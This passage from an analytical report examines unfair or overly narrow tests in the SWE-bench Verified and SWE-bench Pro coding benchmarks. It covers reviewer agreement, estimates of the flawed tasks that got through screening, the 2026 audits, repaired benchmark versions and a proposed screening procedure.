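It is less clear that the engineers in the 2026 audit were stricter. OpenAI did not publish a rating scale for the audit. It defined a narrow test as one that invalidates "many functionally correct submissions", which is a higher bar than missing "some" reasonable solutions. But if the engineers could see the models' failed patches, as Watkins believed, they could count how many good solutions a test rejected, while the 2024 reviewers had to guess. A test like the one in django-11790 could then move from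 a 1 to a 2 even if the standard had not changed.

The distinction between a score of 1 and a score of 2 cannot explain every missed flaw. To pass pylint-4551, a developer has to invent a function called `get_annotation`, which most correct fixes would not include. A reviewer who noticed this would have had little reason to call the rejected solutions unusual.

### How often the reviewers agreed

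If the line was hard to see, reviewers should often have disagreed about which side a task was on. Krippendorff's alpha is a standard way to measure this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a negative number means that they agree less often than that.

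As an example, we can reduce each 2024 rating to a verdict, counting 0 and 1 as a pass and 2 and 3 as a rejection. According to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three reviewers gave the same verdict on the tests of 981 tasks, which leaves 718 tasks with a split verdict. In a split verdict, one reviewer differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs of reviewers disagree. Across all tasks, 1,436 of the 5,097 pairs disagreed, or 28%. If the same verdicts had been assigned to tasks at random, between 44% and 50% of pairs would have disagreed, depending on how many split tasks had two rejections rather than one. Alpha is therefore between 0.36 and 0.43. Oliva and colleagues calculated 0.41 from the individual ratings.

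For the issue text, they report an agreement score of 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another, without explaining the difference. Both are lower than the score for tests, even though reviewers disagreed less often about the issue text, in 23% of pairs. This is because they rejected the issue text less often, so chance alone would have produced disagreement in only about 30% of pairs, which is not much worse than 23%. All three reviewers found the issue text too vague in only 61 of the roughly 651 tasks where at least one did. For tests, all three objected in 321 of the 1,038 tasks with at least one objection.

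Krippendorff gave 0.80 as the customary minimum for his alpha and 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions, according to Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*. OpenAI's reviewers fell far short of both, but so do many people who judge software. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), nine people who rated the readability of pieces of code reached an alpha of only 0.23. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges, given a long prompt with precise definitions, scored 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters. They disagreed on whether to flag 87 of the 500 tasks. If one objection had been enough to remove a task, as it was in 2024, the judges would have removed 204 tasks instead of 117.

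A low alpha was less damaging for OpenAI than for a study that needs one reliable rating per item, because OpenAI's rule required only one reviewer to object. Disagreement did not by itself let a flaw through. Three reviewers who always agreed would have had a perfect alpha but caught no more flaws than one reviewer.

The low alpha means that a task's outcome depended partly on who happened to review it. An alpha of 0.41 implies that roughly 390 of the 718 split tasks had only one reviewer who rejected the tests. That reviewer was equally likely to report first, second or last, so in about 130 of those tasks, the first two reviewers accepted the tests and the last rejected them. All three reviewers accepted the tests in about 660 other tasks, which brings the number accepted by the first two to about 790. The last reviewer therefore rejected the tests in about one in six of the tasks that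 the first two had accepted.

Oliva and colleagues also say that a moderator resolved disagreements, whereas OpenAI describes only taking the most severe rating. The numbers support OpenAI's account. If all three reviewers accepted the tests in about 660 tasks, at least one objected in about 1,039. That nearly matches the 1,038 tasks (61.1%) for which OpenAI reports severe ratings. A moderator who overruled objections would have lowered the number of tasks with severe ratings.

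*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for other programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but had two reviewers compare their answers and agree on a final label. One reviewer's objection could be dropped in that discussion, which could not happen under OpenAI's rule.

### Time and knowledge of the code

Oliva and colleagues also tried to do the screening themselves, applying OpenAI's rating scheme to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a larger collection built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two people rated each task. All seven researchers on the team had worked as professional developers for at least three years. They spent the first week studying OpenAI's published ratings and explanations, and met every day to settle disagreements. They also had guides to each project, written by language models.

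The ratings then took seven weeks and about 882 hours of work, at 20 to 40 minutes for a typical task. Despite weekly meetings, the team never reached an acceptable level of agreement. Its weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue text and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests.

The team agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project it had already discussed in depth. It agreed least in the fourth week, when it worked on SQLGlot and did not know the subject well enough to judge the tests. Oliva and colleagues concluded that such large reviews are impractical without developers who actively contribute to each project. They were presenting an automated alternative, so they had some interest in showing that the manual method works badly. Still, a trained team that talked through its disagreements did somewhat better than OpenAI's reviewers on issue text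 but agreed no more often about tests, so the low agreement about tests in 2024 is not a sign of unusual carelessness.

OpenAI's reviewers did not have to know the projects beforehand, and they had an estimated 27 minutes per review to read everything and write three explanations. In a sample of 110 tasks that Oliva and colleagues examined, the explanation of the test rating was typically about 58 words. An explanation that short can describe a flaw the reviewer has found, but it can't cover everything a long test file requires.

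Knowledge of a project also affects how a reviewer scores missing details. In its July 2026 audit of a later benchmark, OpenAI distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which a developer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from true underspecification. A reviewer who doesn't know the project can't easily tell which of these a missing detail is, and will choose a 1 if they give the maintainers the benefit of the doubt.

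Knowing Django well can also make a reviewer overlook alternatives, because the maintainers' choice may seem so natural. Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right, because two reviewers who know little about number theory could easily agree that the tests in sympy-18199 are fair.

### How many flawed tasks got through

About 539 tasks passed the screening. The 2026 audit implies that 16.4% of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept were flawed. If the same rate held for all 539, the screening let through roughly 88 flawed tasks.

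The number of flawed tasks that the screening caught is harder to determine, because some of the 1,038 tasks with a severe rating for their tests may have been fine. OpenAI expected to have removed too many. If all 1,038 were flawed, the original pool contained 1,126 flawed tasks, and the screening missed 88 of them, or 8%. If each of three independent reviewers catches a flaw with probability *p*, all three miss it with probability (1 − *p*)³. Setting this equal to 8% gives a *p* of about 57%. If only half of the 1,038 were flawed, the screening missed about 15% of the flawed tasks, and each reviewer caught about 47%.

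| | All rejected tests flawed | Half of them flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks caught | 1,038 | 519 |
| Flawed tasks missed | 88 | 88 |
| Share missed | 8% | 15% |
| Share each reviewer would catch | 57% | 47% |

So three reviewers who each catch only about half of the flaws can together catch 85% to 92%. One in six tasks in the benchmark was still flawed because flaws were so common in the original 1,699 tasks. If only 10% of those had been flawed, a filter that misses 8% of flaws would have let through about 13 flawed tasks and some 1,500 fair ones, so less than 1% of the resulting benchmark would have been flawed.

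The calculation makes three large assumptions: that the reviewers' mistakes were independent, that the 2024 and 2026 reviewers meant the same thing by a flaw, and that no tasks outside the 138 OpenAI audited were flawed.

The last of these is almost certainly wrong. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of the 500 tasks, including a few that nearly every leading system solves. If 23% is right, about 126 flawed tasks got through, which is 11% or 20% of all flawed tasks, depending on how many rejections were justified. Each reviewer would then have caught 52% or 42% of the flawed tasks. Oliva and colleagues' automated tool flagged the tests in 52 of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 21%. This adds little support for the 23% figure, because when the team checked a sample, they agreed with only 60% of the tool's verdicts on tests and found it too strict.

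A difference in standards would instead raise the estimated share of flaws each reviewer caught. If half of the 88 tasks deserved a 1 on the 2024 scale, the reviewers rated those correctly and missed only the other 44. Assuming all their rejections were justified, each reviewer would have caught about 66% of the flaws.

### Blind spots that reviewers shared

The published ratings show that the assumption of independent mistakes is wrong too, at least in its simple form. If each reviewer had a 57% chance of catching each of 1,126 flaws, all three would have rejected the tests in about 210 tasks, but they did so in 321. If only half of the rejections were justified, the expected number falls to about 70, which is even further off.

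The likely reason is that some flaws are much easier to see than others. Almost everyone notices a test that demands a long, arbitrary sentence, but nearly all reviewers may miss a composite number in a list of test inputs. Differences between strict and lenient reviewers would not have this effect if OpenAI assigned reviewers to tasks at random, because three randomly chosen reviewers would, on average, let through as many flaws as three reviewers of average strictness.

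An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,021 of the flaws were fairly easy to see, so that each reviewer caught 68% of them, and that the other 105 were hard, so that each reviewer caught 20%. Three reviewers would then miss 87 flaws and unanimously reject 322 tasks, which fits both of the known numbers. Other combinations would fit as well. In this one, more than half of the missed flaws are hard ones, and extra reviewers find them slowly:

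| Reviewers per task | Flaws missed if all are equally visible | Flaws missed if 105 are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 | 87 |
| 4 | 38 | 54 |
| 6 | 7 | 29 |

If nobody could see a certain kind of flaw by reading, no number of reviewers would find it.

Reviewers may have tended to miss the same flaw, tests that require an exact error message, even though OpenAI's instructions warned about it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* dropped 148 tasks, mostly for this flaw, and its totals imply that all three reviewers had accepted the tests in nearly all of them. Those tasks make up 22% of the roughly 660 whose tests all three accepted, although the reviewers were probably right to accept some of them.

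Several reviewers may overlook the same flaw because it matches common practice. When the coding agents Codex and Claude Code judged django-15869, they found other tests in the repository that check the exact text of a deprecation warning, and concluded that the text was part of the intended behaviour and the test was fair. The human reviewers judged this task correctly, but experienced programmers who have seen hundreds of such tests could easily make the agents' mistake, and three reviewers who share that habit do not provide three independent checks.

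### Whether more reviews would have helped

The ratings support Glaese's remark to Latent Space that OpenAI perhaps should have done more than three reviews. If the third reviewer rejected one in six of the tests that two others had accepted, a fourth would probably also have rejected a good many, though somewhat fewer because the first three would have already caught the most visible flaws.

A fourth review would have taken about 240 hours, roughly a tenth of the time the whole screening took. One objection was enough to remove a task, so only the 539 tasks that had passed would have needed another review, at 27 minutes each.

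The size of the benchmark was the bigger obstacle. OpenAI wanted 500 tasks and had 539, so a fourth reviewer who rejected 40 would have left it short. It could have made up the difference with the 595 SWE-bench tasks it had not reviewed, but about two thirds of those would have failed too.

Extra reviewers also reject more fair tasks. If only half of the 2024 rejections were justified, each reviewer wrongly rejected about 19% of the fair tasks, and three together rejected nearly half. Six such reviewers would have rejected 72%. The 2026 audit could use six or more engineers per task without this problem because a second team checked every flaw they reported.

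## The same flaw in SWE-bench Pro and the checks used since

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. People had added missing details to SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions to try to prevent unfair tests. Less than five months after recommending it, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

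### How people filled in the descriptions

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only a line or two.

The tests again come from the projects' own histories. But people wrote the task descriptions, which have up to three parts:

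- The problem statement explains the bug or feature in the style of a GitHub issue. The writers put it together from the original issue, the pull request and the commit messages.
- The requirements list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement gives that message.
- The interface gives the names, inputs and file locations of new functions or classes that the tests use. Not every task needs one.

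An interface section would have fixed the import problem in pylint-4551 by naming `get_annotation`. In one SWE-bench Pro task, which adds Google Books as a data source for the website Open Library, the requirements name the new function `stage_from_google_books` and the file it belongs in.

The people who wrote these sections for SWE-bench Pro had to compare the tests with the description and find everything the description left out. The 2024 reviewers had to make the same comparison, but they could reject a task after finding one serious gap.

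People also checked each FAIL_TO_PASS test and dropped it if it was too broad or irrelevant to the description. That check was aimed at wide tests, and the benchmark relied on the written requirements to deal with narrow ones.

With only the problem statement, GPT-5 solved 8.4% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 8.2%. With the additions, they solved 25.9% and 22.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to tests that reject valid solutions when a model has to choose its own names and behaviour. Some of the difference may also arise because the requirements help models find the code they need to change. In the Google Books task, the requirements name four files to change.

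### Why OpenAI recommended it

OpenAI's reason was contamination. It had tested whether models could reproduce the original fixes, and reported that contamination was much rarer and milder in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI called the new benchmark "not perfect", but its post doesn't mention any review of the tests.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the requested feature, and many requirements went far beyond what the tests needed. In one task, from the project flipt, the developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of", and their test expected the wrong answer. They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark used the old test, so a correct solution would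 fail.

In May the company Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model set-ups on each and had a language model judge the solutions. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the solutions that the judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve promotes itself partly through a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, which did far better in the same comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

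### The July 2026 audit

By July, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI examined the benchmark much as it had examined SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter used the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times independently. They could read the project's code, run the tests and look at how models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision on each task. In total, 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were judged broken.

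In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% is between the two results.

"Broken" here includes tests that accept incomplete solutions, so it is a broader category than in most of the SWE-bench Verified audit. The engineers chose such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' total is 24.7% and the agents' is 23.3%, so the two groups nearly agreed on how many tasks were broken in other ways.

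One of OpenAI's examples shows that written requirements can introduce errors. The task, again from Open Library, is to convert entries in a table of contents to text. The description specifies the exact output and gives examples with one space at the start of a line, but the test requires two. A model that follows the description exactly fails. It would have had a better chance if the description hadn't mentioned spacing and had left it to copy the existing code.

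OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing AI systems.

### How the review differed from the 2024 screening

| | 2024 screening | July 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 1,699 drawn at random | 286 flagged by an automated filter |
| Engineers per task | Three | Five |
| Training | Tests based on 50 tasks, with feedback | Benchmark goals, known types of flaw and edge cases |
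| Seen before judging the tests | Pull request, issue text, gold patch, tests | Task description, gold patch, tests |
| Seen afterwards | Nothing further | Models' attempts and the automated analysis |
| If reviewers disagreed | The most severe rating counted | Further review |

OpenAI had also trained its 2024 reviewers on known flaws, warning them about unstated names and messages. By July 2026, however, it knew which flaws those reviewers had missed and could include them in the training. It hasn't published the training, so outsiders can't tell how much better it was.

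The 2024 reviewers' first opinion was final, while the 2026 engineers could revise theirs after reading the automated analysis and the record of a model's attempt. Withholding this material at first was sensible, because an engineer who starts with a list of alleged flaws may simply agree with it.

In 2024, nobody checked whether an objection was right or looked again at a task that all three reviewers had passed with low confidence. In 2026, either disagreement or low confidence led to another review, which could correct a mistaken pass.

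The engineers saw the gold patch before their first judgment, as the 2024 reviewers had, and still found 249 broken tasks. This is further evidence that people can recognize an unfair test after seeing the patch, though seeing it may make that harder.

The audit can't show how much the new steps helped. The engineers judged 87% of the tasks they reviewed to be broken, but a filter had already flagged those tasks as suspicious, and the engineers probably knew this. No engineer reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also hasn't said how many engineers changed their minds after seeing a model's attempt. If many did, Olivia Watkins's explanation for the 2024 failure would look much stronger; otherwise, the attempts added little.

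Other reviews of the same 731 tasks found similar numbers. Aggarwal and Hu used two language-model judges to look only for tests that reject correct fixes, and flagged 258 tasks (35%). *SWEPatchTest* (2026) selected 461 tasks for a study that required reliable tests, after a language model scored the tasks and people checked the results. It excluded the other 270 (37%), but its score penalized weak tests as well as those that reject correct fixes.

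### Two repaired versions

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, released in 2026, collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, 75 of the revisions were for narrow tests, which required particular strings, data types, orderings or results at boundary values that the task did not specify. SWE-Bench Pro Verified checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks. Because it started from public reports, it would have missed any flaw that nobody had reported.

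Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks instead. They repaired 391, discarded 89 and kept 642. The total of 480 changed tasks sounds alarming, but about half had faults in the grading program or the software environment:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
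| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The tasks with unstated or contradicted requirements total 156, or 21% of the benchmark. That share is close to OpenAI's 23% to 25% for faults other than weak tests. It is also the better figure to compare with the flaws in SWE-bench Verified.

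Dan and colleagues looked for flaws in two ways, and the results bear on whether reviewers need to see a competing solution. First, an AI agent compared each task's description with its tests and original fix, without running any code, and a person reviewed the agent's reports. This flagged 161 tasks. Then four AI set-ups attempted every task, and a language model read the failures to decide whether they were caused by the set-up's mistakes or by flaws in the task. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first method had missed.

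In one of those cases, from the security scanner vuls, a model had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The description said to use the application's folder name if its proper name was unreadable, and to preserve names exactly. Two set-ups returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original fix removes ".app". A reader could easily accept "Sample" as the application's name, but the gap between the description and the test is obvious once two competent solutions return something else.

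This is good evidence for Watkins's view, although the first reader was an AI agent rather than a person. The 39 are also unconfirmed flags. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often when the alleged flaw was that the description gave away the solution.

Both kinds of flag missed many flawed tasks. Of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements, only 25 had a confirmed flag. Engineers found the other 94 in a final review of the whole benchmark. Many of these were probably small omissions that good models usually guess correctly, such as an exact value or the order of a list. Even so, OpenAI's July audit may have missed similar flaws, because engineers saw only flagged tasks.

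After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and each task was solved by at least one leading model. So every task is solvable, but some tests may still be unfair, since the models may have passed them by remembering the original fixes.

### Stating the requirement or loosening the test

Dan and colleagues repaired hidden requirements by adding them to the task description. If a test checks some behaviour, the description must state that behaviour but not how the original fix produces it. They never changed a test to match a description, because they thought a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures.

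When they added to the vuls task description that the `.app` ending should be removed, all five systems they tested solved the task, which none had done before. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in the SWE-Gym collection, using a small model that attempted each task eight times. Adding the missing requirement raised the number of successes by 2.1 on average, with no change on tasks whose descriptions stayed the same. In one task, a single added sentence raised successes from zero to seven.

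The main risk is giving away the solution. One description in SWE-bench Pro specified the function and the block of error-handling code to change, when it only needed to specify which error the user should get. Too much detail can also turn the task mostly into following instructions. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) presents the Google Books task as an example. Its description has about 6,000 characters and 39 names from the code, unlike the short, incomplete requests that developers often get.

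Changing the task description cannot fix some tests. If a test calls a private helper function, the description would have to dictate the design to make the test fair. Zhang and colleagues ruled out 471 tasks because no change to the description would help, often for this reason. They tried to repair 588 others but accepted only 184. Most of the rest failed the researchers' checks, which included using two language models to look for leaked solutions.

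Loosening the test leaves the original request unchanged and lets developers make their own choices, but it risks letting wrong solutions pass, as Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test for pylint-4661 would with some. A loosened test therefore also needs to be checked against plausible wrong solutions, which Aggarwal and Hu's automatic checks did not include.

The better choice depends on the flaw, as the four tasks from SWE-bench Verified show:

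| Task | Adding to the description | Loosening the test |
|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | Would have to name `get_annotation` and explain what it takes and returns | Could check the finished diagram instead |
| django-14725 | Could name `edit_only` and give away very little | Hard, because a test needs some name for the option |
| sympy-18199 | Could include the two missing issues, making a much harder task | Could drop the checks for those issues |
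| pylint-4661 | Would have to replace the directory the user asked for | Could accept either directory |

If a test requires an arbitrary name or message, the description should usually include it, since knowing it barely helps a developer solve the problem. If a test examines the inner workings of one fix, testing the result instead is better but takes more work. Dan and colleagues kept the tests as they were and discarded such tasks, because describing the inner workings would have given the solution away.

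Snorkel AI uses a third approach: an AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests for each submitted solution. These tests could use whatever name a developer chose. But the agent may test two solutions to the same task differently, and its mistakes affect the score.

Maintainers have to decide what a reasonable developer could infer, whichever repair they choose. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an account of repairs to the benchmark Terminal-Bench, also says that repairs need human judgment. Terminal-Bench's maintainers reviewed AI-generated proposals and released the accepted changes as version 2.1. The new version number matters because scores from before and after a repair are not comparable.

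### A procedure for screening tasks

These reviews suggest the following way to screen a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified:

1. List everything the FAIL_TO_PASS tests demand, including imported names, parameters, exact values, messages and the order of results.
2. For each demand, find the sentence in the issue or the existing code that settles it. A script can do part of this by searching both for every name used in the tests.
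3. If a demand has no source, write a fix that does what the issue asks but differs on that point.
4. Run the tests on this fix. If it fails because of that point, have someone else decide whether it was a reasonable solution.
5. Have strong models attempt every task, and re-check the ones they fail.

For django-14725, the list would include `edit_only`. The reviewer would search for that name in the issue and the old code. If it appeared in neither, the reviewer would write a version that uses `can_create` instead and confirm that it fails.

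Zhang and colleagues carried out the first four steps on SWE-Gym with two AI models. Both models rated every assertion in the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, with a summary of the relevant code that showed whether each unfamiliar name already existed in the project. For each suspicious assertion, AI agents then wrote a different fix and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a fix they considered reasonable.

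The differing fixes were mostly sound apart from the disputed detail, since 98% of them passed all the PASS_TO_PASS tests. Whether they were reasonable remained a matter of opinion. Two researchers judged 45 of the suspicious assertions without knowing the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them both agreed that the description and the code left the detail open. The models may therefore have been too strict in about a quarter of cases. They seem to have missed few flaws, since only two of 79 randomly chosen tasks that had passed the rating step had a flaw when the researchers had them examined more thoroughly.

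The evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Measured benefit | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| List demands and find their sources | Judges told to do this found 22 of 30 unfair SWE-bench Pro tasks, against 16 with a one-paragraph prompt | $94 for two models to read 1,343 tasks |
| Write and run a differing fix | Together with a debate between the models, cleared 171 of 374 doubtful tasks | At least $1.30 per task for the whole audit |
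| Re-check tasks that strong models fail | Flagged 39 tasks that reading had missed | Four attempts at each of 731 tasks |

The judges in the first row also had to describe a differing fix, so the gain doesn't come only from making the list. It is also hard to separate the benefit of running the fix from that of the debate. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the two models' first ratings, based on reading alone, matched the final verdicts on 91% and 95% of tasks. But those ratings influenced the verdicts, which explains some of the agreement.

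At these prices, having two models read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $35, and the fuller audit would cost at least $650. Human review is still the larger expense. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. The 2024 screening took an estimated 80 minutes per task, with three reviewers each reading the whole task.

Some of those 404 hours went on a further check that is useful after a repair. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix solved the task from the new description, and Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if that solution passed. This is the only step in any of these reviews in which a person works from the task description to a solution, as a model must. They don't report how many repairs failed the check.

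Re-checking the tasks that models fail is the most efficient way to start, but it can't replace reading the other tasks. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found unfair tests in 74% of the tasks that their small model never solved and in 20% of those it solved on only some attempts.
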